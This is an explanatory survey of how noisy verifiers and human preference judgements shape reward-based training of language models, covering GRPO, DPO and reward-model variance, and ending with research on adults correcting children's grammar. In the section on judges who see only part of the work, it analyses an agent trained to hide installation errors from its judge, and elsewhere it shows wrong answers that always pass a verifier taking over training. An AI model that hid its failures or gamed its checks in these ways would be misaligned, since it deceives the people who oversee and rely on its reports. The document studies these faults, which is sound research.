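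These are numbers of examples, not computing steps. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the examples can be computationally intractable even for very simple kinds of rules, although they found a fast method for one important class.

The result depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird cite a theorem by Kearns and Li about an opponent who can replace some of the examples. For a wide range of problems, no learner can reach an error of ε if the opponent controls a share ε or more of the examples. With enough examples, the official could cope with random errors in 40 per cent of the labels. But if a smuggling ring controlled 20 per cent of the training cases, the official could not get the error down to 20 per cent.

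### How verifier errors weaken or reverse the reward

A verifier may accept wrong responses at one rate and reject right ones at another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed how the two rates combine in GRPO, the training recipe that scores each response relative to its group. Let *a* be the share of right responses that the verifier accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones. The difference, J = a − b, is *Youden's index*. Let w be the probability that the model's response to a prompt is wrong, and let the reward be 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. In a large group:

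1. The mean reward is q = (1 − w)a + wb = a − Jw.
2. The standard deviation of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
3. A right response earns *a* on average, so its expected advantage is (a − q)/σ = Jw/σ.
4. A wrong response earns *b* on average, so its expected advantage is (b − q)/σ = −J(1 − w)/σ.
5. The gap between them is therefore J/σ.

Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines whether training makes right responses more likely (J > 0) or less likely (J < 0). When J is zero, the reward favors neither right nor wrong responses on average, though some models have improved when trained on random rewards.

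Suppose 40 per cent of a model's responses are right, and the verifier accepts 80 per cent of right responses and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Then J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, q = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and σ = 0.5, so the gap is J/σ = 1.0. With a perfect verifier, J = 1, q = 0.4 and σ = 0.49, and the gap is about 2.04, so the verifier's errors roughly halve the push towards right responses.

Rad and colleagues tested the boundary at J = 0 by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They ran each program against a set of tests to get its true mark, then corrupted the marks at random, at fixed rates. They went through about 10,200 training problems twice, with eight responses per problem each time, and repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of held-out problems at the first attempt.

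| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the formula predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that overlong responses, which the training software cut off and scored zero, may have lowered J further.

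The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. On a problem the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, the gap J/σ is 1.56 if the verifier accepts no wrong programs and 0.68 if it accepts 70 per cent of them. When right answers are rare, a pass from a strict verifier is much more informative than a pass from a lenient one. Rad and colleagues link the difference to the speed of learning late in training, but that part of their theory favours the verifier that never rejects a right program, and that verifier did worse.

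They also conclude that errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided that J is positive. Their runs were too short to test this, and the noisy ones were still behind when training stopped. Even in theory, the delay can be more than a constant factor. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any false negatives it falls only as 1/t. Late in training, cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes ten times the total training time, instead of about three times. The conclusion fails if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as many training methods do. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a weaker reward means lower final accuracy.

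None of this helps a model that never samples a right answer. In Rad and colleagues' equations, w changes at a rate proportional to (J/σ)w²(1 − w)², which is zero when every answer is wrong (w = 1), however good the verifier is. A very small chance of sampling a right answer is little better in practice. If one response in a thousand is right, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight will contain a right one. In the other groups, an accurate verifier gives eight zeros, and a faulty one rewards some wrong answers over others. The equations treat each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so practice on easier problems can make right answers to harder ones more likely.

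### When errors affect a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analysed a verifier that, with probability p, inverts every mark in a group at once. Each reward r becomes 1 − r and the group mean m becomes 1 − m. A response's distance from the mean therefore changes sign, because (1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m), while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage A becomes −A, so the expected advantage is

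(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

In the group of answers to 17 × 24, where only 408 was right, inverting each reward with probability p = 0.2 reduces the expected advantage of 408 from +1.73 to +1.04 and changes that of each wrong answer from −0.58 to −0.35. The expected advantages keep their signs as long as p is below one half.

The formula holds only if the inversion applies to every response. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments, a response without a code block received a fixed penalty of −0.25 even in inverted groups, so the reward still favoured correctly formatted responses at p = 0.5.

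The same error rates can also produce different signals. Suppose the verifier makes two independent draws for each group, one with a 20 per cent chance of rejecting all the right responses and the other with a 20 per cent chance of accepting all the wrong ones. If only one of these errors happens, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. So 64 per cent of groups keep their advantages, 4 per cent have them inverted, and 32 per cent have advantages of zero. The expected advantage is again 0.6A, but its variance is half as large as with a single draw.

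The simple scaling no longer holds with clipping, a common safeguard against large updates. Training often takes several steps on the same responses. For each word or word fragment, the software computes ρ, its current probability under the model divided by its probability when the model produced the response. The training objective uses the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where ρ′ is ρ limited to a fixed range (0.8 to 1.28 in Plesner and colleagues' runs).

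Suppose ρ has reached 1.5 and A = 1. The objective is 1.28 with the true marks and −1.5 with inverted marks. At p = 0.5 these average −0.11 rather than 0, and the objective improves if ρ falls back towards 1.28. The (1 − 2p) formula therefore gives the exact gradient at the first step, when every ρ equals 1, and for as long as the ratios stay within the range. Outside the range, the errors also pull the model back towards its earlier version.

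### Why average error rates mislead

If the verifier errs independently on each check, a wrong response that passes once may well fail the next time, and the errors largely cancel over many samples.

A wrong answer key makes the same error every time. If the key lists 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, then in the group of four answers 398 gets an advantage of +1.73 and 408 gets −0.58. J is negative on this prompt, and more training makes the problem worse, even if the key is right about nearly everything else and the average J is high. If the model never samples 398, however, every answer gets an advantage of zero and the prompt has no effect. A model that memorises an answer for each prompt will memorise the wrong ones too, but for a model learning a general method of multiplication, scattered mistakes act much like the official's random label errors, since no sensible method would reproduce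 them.

Reward errors tied to a feature of the response are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that feature. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that language models acting as judges accepted 35 to 67 per cent of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

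Angluin and Laird give a small example of how such errors can mislead a learner even when most labels are right. Two items, *a* and *b*, make up 10 and 90 per cent of the examples, and both belong to the target set. Labels for *a* are wrong 60 per cent of the time and labels for *b* 48 per cent, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2 per cent of all labels. The rule that only *b* belongs disagrees with 47.2 per cent, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose it, and more examples make this more certain.

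In reinforcement learning the problem can grow during training, because the model learns to produce more of whatever passes. Suppose again that 40 per cent of responses are right and pass 80 per cent of the time. Another 59 per cent are ordinary wrong answers, which pass 30 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent are rare wrong answers that always pass. The verifier accepts 31 per cent of wrong answers overall, so J starts at 0.49, well above zero. But the expected advantage is highest for the rare wrong answers, at +0.99, compared with +0.59 for right answers and −0.41 for ordinary wrong ones.

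In each round, a simple update rule multiplies each kind's share by *e* raised to the power of its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. Rad and colleagues derive a rule of this form for training that penalises large steps. The version here omits the division by the standard deviation, which affects only how fast the shares change.

| Rounds | Right | Ordinary wrong | Always accepted but wrong | J |
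|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59% | 1% | +0.49 |
| 5 | 84% | 10% | 6% | +0.25 |
| 10 | 84% | 1% | 15% | −0.16 |
| 20 | 42% | 0% | 58% | −0.20 |
| 30 | 9% | 0% | 91% | −0.20 |

Accuracy peaks at about 87 per cent after seven rounds, just as J reaches zero, and then collapses. The verifier has not changed, but training has removed the wrong answers that it usually caught, leaving mostly those that it always accepts. Someone who measured J at the start would have expected steady improvement. Under plain GRPO, the always-accepted wrong answers spread more slowly, because how strongly training changes the probability of each kind of response also depends on how often the model produces it. Although rare at first, these answers still become dominant eventually if the model keeps sampling them.

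Rad and colleagues allow J to change during training, but their derivation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass the verifier. Without that assumption, J indicates only whether right answers are currently becoming more common. The eventual outcome depends on which kind of response the model can produce that the verifier accepts most often.

### Correcting for known error rates

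A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai and colleagues derive two such adjustments. Their *backward correction* replaces each mark R, which is 1 or 0, with

(R − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

For the verifier that accepts 80 per cent of right responses and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the denominator J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a pass becomes (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a fail becomes −0.3/0.5 = −0.6. A right response then earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, which are the true rewards. However, dividing by a small J magnifies random variation. At J = 0.1, the corrected rewards for a pass and a fail differ by 10.

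The *forward correction* requires only the false negative rate, f. It scales each response's effect on the model's update by a weight, which is f if the response is accepted and f − 1 if it is rejected. With f = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5 for a wrong one. Lowering the probability of wrong responses makes right ones more likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

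Ordinary GRPO cancels both corrections because it uses only each response's score relative to its group. If two of four responses pass, the backward-corrected rewards of 1.4, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.6 give the same advantages as the original 1, 1, 0 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip group normalisation and use the corrected values directly.

They describe the uncorrected update as biased, but under their own assumptions only its size is biased. The average noisy reward equals J times the true reward plus a constant, and the constant does not affect the expected update. Before normalisation and clipping, the expected uncorrected update therefore has the right direction and J times the correct size. The backward correction restores the correct size, which matters when the reward is weighed against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

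Both corrections assume that the verifier has the same error rates for every kind of response, so they can't fix the example in which a rare wrong answer always passes. With the average error rates from that example, the backward correction gives right answers an average reward of 1.0 and the rare wrong answer 1.41. The correction shifts and rescales the rewards, so the response that passes most often still gets the highest reward.

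Cai and colleagues tested a milder violation in mathematics training. Their simulated verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers, and rejected 5 per cent of right answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent after uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2 per cent with the backward correction and 31.9 per cent with the forward one. Right answers in every format still passed more often than wrong ones, so the theory predicts slower learning without a correction, not the observed loss of accuracy.

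Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate by sending a random tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. If the main verifier accepts 100 answers and the second one overturns three rejections in its sample, this implies about 30 false negatives in all, and the estimated rate is 30/130, or 23 per cent. This assumes that the second verifier is right and that the main one accepts no wrong answers. Angluin and Laird's learner can estimate the labels' error rate, η, from the noisy labels alone, because with enough examples the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels comes close to η. This works only because the true rule is on the learner's list and every label is equally likely to be wrong.

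## What preference comparisons can and cannot tell a reward model

Many tasks lack even a faulty verifier. No program can mark a letter of advice right or wrong, and people struggle to put a number on one, but they can usually say which of two attempts they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues turned such judgements into a reward for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough to teach most of the tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking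 of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Preference training has three steps:

1. Collect pairs. Sample two responses to a prompt *x* and ask a judge which is better. Call the preferred one *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻.
2. Fit a reward model *r*. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that a judge prefers response *a* to response *b* with probability σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Fitting minimises the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).
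3. Train the policy π to maximise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, π₀, and β sets the price of moving.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, and judges compare only A with B and B with C. They prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 75%. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these shares, so σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 0.75, which gives *r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between B and C is the same. Rewards of 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.10 for C therefore fit the data. They imply that judges would prefer A to C 90% of the time, although no judge compared the two.

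The objective in step 3 has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). If the starting model produces only these three answers, equally often, then with β = 1 the best policy produces them in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, or 69, 23 and 8 per cent of the time. Halving β changes the ratio to 81 : 9 : 1, or 89, 10 and 1 per cent.

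Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this solution round. Any reward function equals β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)) for its best policy π, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)]).

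*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) minimises this loss on the collected pairs. It needs no separate reward model and samples no new responses during training, but it relies on the same comparisons and the same assumptions about the judges.

### What a comparison leaves open

The example did not depend on what the three answers were. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and A, B and C are 408, 400 and 398. Training has then made the right answer, 408, the most likely one. Now suppose A, B and C are 400, 398 and 338, which are all wrong, and that judges who know the right answer prefer the closer number in the same proportions as before. The majority judges every comparison accurately, but the loss and the fitted rewards are the same as before, so the trained policy answers 400 in 69 per cent of cases.

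Adding 100 to rewards of 1.10, 0 and −1.10 leaves every difference unchanged, so 101.10, 100 and 98.90 fit the comparisons equally well. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero, so a score above zero on that scale does not mean that a response is right.

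The missing constant is harmless for the training in step 3, because the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. It matters when a system must decide whether its best answer is good enough to show. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) shows that it also matters in tasks that can end early. For example, one reward function might give a robot in a maze −1 for every step, and another might give it +1. A judge who compares clips of equal length would have the same preferences under both, because the clips' totals shift by the same amount. But the first reward makes the robot leave as fast as it can, and the second makes it stay forever.

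Scores for different prompts are not comparable either. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, comparisons determine scores up to one constant only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Judges of language models normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain links responses to different prompts. A neural network still scores every response, but *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that these scores can be meaningfully compared only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect.

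A comparison of two wrong answers can still teach a model something about the right one. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the language model Llama 3 8B on sets of 4,000 pairs of wrong answers. One task was to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. After training, the answers that were still wrong were up to 9 per cent less wrong, and up to 7 per cent of answers became correct. Language models had supplied most of the preferences, and their judgements were right at most 71 per cent of the time. The improvement is plausible where moving from the worse answer to the better one also leads towards the right one, as with path lengths, because the model can continue in that direction. A preference for the better-written of two false biographies would not indicate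 what the true facts are.

DPO can also shift probability to answers that nobody compared, because its loss constrains only ratios. Suppose that the starting model gives 400 and 398 a probability of 20 per cent each, and that β = 1. Changing these probabilities to 30 and 10 per cent triples the ratio of 400 to 398, and so does changing them to 6 and 2 per cent, so the loss is the same in both cases. In the second case, the total probability of all other responses rises from 60 to 92 per cent, but this comparison does not show whether 408 becomes more likely.

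Comparisons omit the standard that a response has to meet. Judges can be asked for absolute verdicts as well, but their standards can change. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has a button for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. On average 17 per cent of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair the share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The comparisons were more stable: among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. In their account, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below a threshold, and that threshold rose as other models improved. An answer key for arithmetic would not drift in this way, because it does not depend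 on what people find acceptable.

### Judges who make random mistakes

Suppose each recorded preference has the same independent chance ε of being the reverse of what the judge really thought. If the true share of judgements in favour of A is *p*, the recorded share is ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, as with the customs official's labels. As long as ε is below one half, the majority still favours the same option, but by a smaller margin. With ε = 0.2, a share of 75 per cent becomes 65 per cent, and the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62.

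Errors shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, which can change the ranking when judges have not compared every pair. Suppose A beats C 98 per cent of the time, a true gap of 4, while B beats D and D beats C 82 per cent of the time each, a true gap of 1.5 in both cases. A is then 4 above C and B is 3 above C, so A is better than B. With ε = 0.2, the recorded win shares fall to 79 per cent for A over C and 69 per cent for each of the other two pairs. The fitted reward puts A 1.32 above C and B 1.61 above C, so B ranks first, and more comparisons of the same three pairs would not correct the mistake. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the ranking does not change, because the fit orders responses by their average share of wins, and the errors change every average *w* to ε + (1 − 2ε)*w*, which preserves the order.

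A model of the judges that includes their mistakes avoids the distortion. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which amounts to ε = 0.05, because people err at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the DPO loss in a similar spirit. If *L*(*a*, *b*) is the loss on a pair in which *a* is recorded as the winner, their version is

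[(1 − ε)*L*(*y*⁺, *y*⁻) − ε*L*(*y*⁻, *y*⁺)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random errors, this loss equals the loss on the true labels, just as the backward correction recovers the true reward from a faulty verifier. The proven bound on the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. At ε = 0.4, the same guarantee therefore requires 25 times as many comparisons as with perfect labels. An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This keeps the model from becoming more than 1 − ε certain of any label, but it leaves a bias.

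Both variants assume that the developer knows the error rate ε and that it is the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by trying several values on held-out data. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) replaces the error rate with a parameter that gives some pairs more weight than others, which may also need tuning for each task. Some correction is worth having, because plain DPO does worse as more labels are reversed. In the experiments of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), judges preferred a model trained with plain DPO on labels of which a tenth were reversed to one trained on clean labels 46 per cent of the time. When three tenths were reversed, the figure was 35 per cent.

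### Mistakes that depend on the response

Real judges err more often on some comparisons than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, are unreliable, and argues that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. A low average error rate then offers no more protection than it does with a verifier. For example, if judges prefer the wrong answer in 60 per cent of the pairs where it is the more fluent one, the fitted reward favours fluent wrong answers.

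*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that gives each pair its own probability of being mislabeled. A pair at 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the update can reverse, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded label. The difficulty is estimating those probabilities. A method that flags labels because they differ from the model's predictions will also flag correct labels that the model has not yet learned from.

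Some faults in judging cannot be detected from the comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses judges who do not look closely and fall back on defaults, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. If such a judge adds 0.5 to an answer's score for being correct and 1.0 for being short, a short wrong answer beats a long right one 62 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences perfectly by counting brevity as part of the reward, so a developer who checks how well the reward model predicts new comparisons will not detect the fault. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, no other form of reward model can separate what judges value from what they notice and what they assume.

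The way developers build pairs can have the same effect. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) consider pairs in which the preferred response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. The fitted reward for a response is then the logarithm of the first source's probability of producing it divided by the second's. If a strong model supplies the preferred responses and a weak model the rejected ones, a mistake that the strong model makes three times as often as the weak one gets a reward of ln 3, which equals the difference in reward between A and B when A wins three comparisons in four.

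Reward models confuse good answers with correct ones. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a reward model's scores for right and wrong answers overlapped substantially on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some correct answers scored below wrong answers to the same problem. The missing constant cannot explain this ordering, because it is the same for all answers to a problem.

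### Judges who disagree

The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. If there is one true preference for each pair and each contractor independently gets it wrong with probability ε, two contractors agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 73 per cent when ε is about 0.16. But the same agreement would result if nobody made mistakes and 16 per cent of contractors had the opposite preferences. Corrections for random error would treat that minority's preferences as noise.

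Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when judges differ, a single fitted reward ranks responses by their average probability of being preferred to the others, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. This result assumes unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

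A reward model's ranking can differ from what most judges prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. Y beats X only 40 per cent of the time but always beats Z, so its average is 70 per cent. The fitted reward therefore puts Y first, although most judges prefer X to both alternatives. Without Z in the data, X would come first. The ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other responses the developer included.

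The Borda count also ignores how much each judge cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning them adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but four users out of five prefer the response that leaves them out, so the fitted reward is lower for the response that mentions them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average value if individual judges' departures from the average are random, with the same distribution for every response.

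If 60 per cent of judges share a false belief, a response that repeats it will beat a true one in 60 per cent of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from the same population makes the reward model more likely to score the false response higher.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible rewards to each response instead of a single number. HH-RLHF mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and an ordinary reward model trained on both scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring each response by a value near the bottom of its range cut this to 13 per cent in the better of two versions. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that when the ranges are bell curves, comparisons cannot determine both their centres and their widths. Labels that record whether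 each response clears two fixed quality thresholds supply the missing information, so here too it has to come from absolute judgements.

### Judges who see only part of the work

A user who asks a chatbot to search the web sees the answer but may not see the pages it came from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what preference training does in such cases. The paper builds on a result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). If judges see everything and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the total value of each course of action up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

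Judges who see only part of the work have to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues assume that such a judge rates each course of action by its expected value, given what the judge saw and believes. Training then finds the policy that looks best to the judge.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. Suppose, using invented values, that installation succeeds half the time and that success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. An agent that lets errors show averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and one that hides them averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. A judge who sees no mention of the installation can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If the judge thinks a hidden failure has probability *q*, the judge values such a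 log at −6*q*, and the agent that hides errors seems to average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6*q* = 5 − 3*q*. That is more than 3 whenever *q* is below two thirds. A moderately suspicious judge, with *q* = 0.2, rates hiding errors at 4.4 and so trains the agent to do it.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better than the alternative partly because it makes the judge overestimate it more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the policy corrects a judge's underestimate at the expense of actual performance. In a second example, a successful installation prints nothing by default, and a judge who assumes that silence means nothing happened teaches the agent to print long logs that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when what the judge sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but is not optimal must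 show at least one of these faults compared with an optimal policy that does not look best. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same judgements.

A developer who knew exactly what judges see and believe could only partly correct for their limited view. If two reward functions differ only in ways that the judge's beliefs average out, they produce the same choices, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two values. A reward function that places a high value on success with errors suppressed fits the data as well as the true one. In the second example, there is no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, and in three of the four settings, training that took account of the judge's limited view found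 the best policy where ordinary training had not. However, the simulations involve a handful of actions and a judge whose beliefs the researchers specified, and nobody has a list of a real judge's beliefs.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training may be very slow even when the reward model has none of these faults and ranks every pair of responses correctly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. The speed of training also depends on *reward variance*, how widely the rewards differ among the responses that the policy is likely to produce.

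If a policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, the reward variance is 0.25. If the rewards are 0.01 and −0.01, the ranking is the same, but the variance is 0.0001 and the initial gradient towards the better response is 50 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The variance falls by a factor of 2,500 between these two cases, so the guaranteed minimum time is about 14 times as long.

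How useful a reward model is for training depends on the policy being trained, and a very inaccurate reward model can train some policies faster than a more accurate one. Suppose a reward model scores 100 possible responses, giving the best one a high reward and the other 99 similar low rewards, in reverse order of quality. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, the ones that include the best response, so its accuracy is 2 per cent. If the policy already produces the best response reasonably often, training will quickly make that response dominant. But the same reward model is nearly useless for a policy that almost never produces the best response, because the responses that do appear all get similar rewards.

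Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a high-quality reward model standing in for human preferences. They compared five ordinary reward models with one that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar scores. Of the five, the model with the highest reward variance ranked only 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. Its variance was 0.63, against 0.11 for the perfectly accurate model. The policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation arose partly because the researchers deliberately included an accurate model with low variance, and a handful of reward models is too few to establish a general correlation.

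These experiments used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division would cancel a uniform shrinking of the rewards, but it would also magnify any noise in them. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with GRPO.

For roughly the first two passes, training with one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than training with the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.26. This advantage disappeared with longer training. Under the inaccurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

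## What records and experiments show about the correction of children

Braine had only a few observations to support his claims that children get little correction and ignore much of what they get. Since then, researchers have compared adults' replies to thousands of children's correct and incorrect sentences, and some have tested whether children's grammar improves after such replies.

### What Brown and Hanlon counted

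Brown and Hanlon (1970) used recordings of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with adults. According to Seedhouse (2010), in *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*, they listed the exchanges in which a parent replied with approval, such as "That's right" or "Very good", or disapproval, such as "That's wrong" or "No". They then compared the grammar of the sentences that received each kind of reply, and found not "even a shred of evidence" that approval or disapproval depended on syntax. The parents were reacting to whether the child's statement was true. When Adam said "And Walt Disney comes on Tuesday", which is grammatical, his mother answered "No, he does not." Brown later remarked that the result surprises most middle-class parents, who generally believe they correct their children's speech.

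Seedhouse thinks the parents were right. A search for "no" and "that's wrong" finds only corrections that contain those words, and an adult who wants to keep a conversation going usually corrects a child in some other way. Seedhouse reread one transcript, which covers two hours of Adam at three years and four months, out of about 110 hours of recordings. Seedhouse counted an exchange as a correction if an adult changed the grammar of something Adam had said and Adam then adopted the change. In one exchange, Adam asked "did he took his pencil sharpener?", his mother replied "did he take his pencil sharpener?", and a few lines later Adam asked "did he take it?" Seedhouse found five clear cases like this and one doubtful one. In eleven others, an adult corrected a faulty sentence and Adam showed no sign of noticing. Adults did not correct the vast majority of his errors.

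So Brown and Hanlon's result does not mean that parents never correct grammar. But five successes don't show that the corrections taught Adam anything, because children often switch between right and wrong forms without prompting. Judging the effect would require knowing how often Adam improved after replies that corrected nothing. One of the five successes was also only partial, because Adam added the missing "it" but dropped the "did". He asked "did you put away?", the researcher answered "I put it away", and Adam then asked "why you put it away?" and "where it went?"

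### Signals in ordinary replies

In the 1980s, researchers turned to replies that might hint at an error without naming it. An adult can recast a child's sentence, repeat it, ask "What?" or carry on with the conversation (a *move-on*). In Morgan and colleagues' example of a move-on, a child said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and the adult answered "That's right."

Several teams found that adults reply differently to children's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984) studied 40 mothers with children aged two to five. Only the mothers of two-year-olds repeated faulty sentences, in whole or in part, more often than correct ones, and they repeated just 21 per cent of the faulty ones. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) found that four mothers of two-year-olds used more repetitions and clarification questions after errors. Bohannon and Stanowicz (1988) reported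 that adults recast 15 per cent of faulty sentences. In *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, Nikolaus and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a much larger collection of transcripts. Caregivers were more likely to acknowledge grammatical sentences and to ask for clarification of ungrammatical ones.

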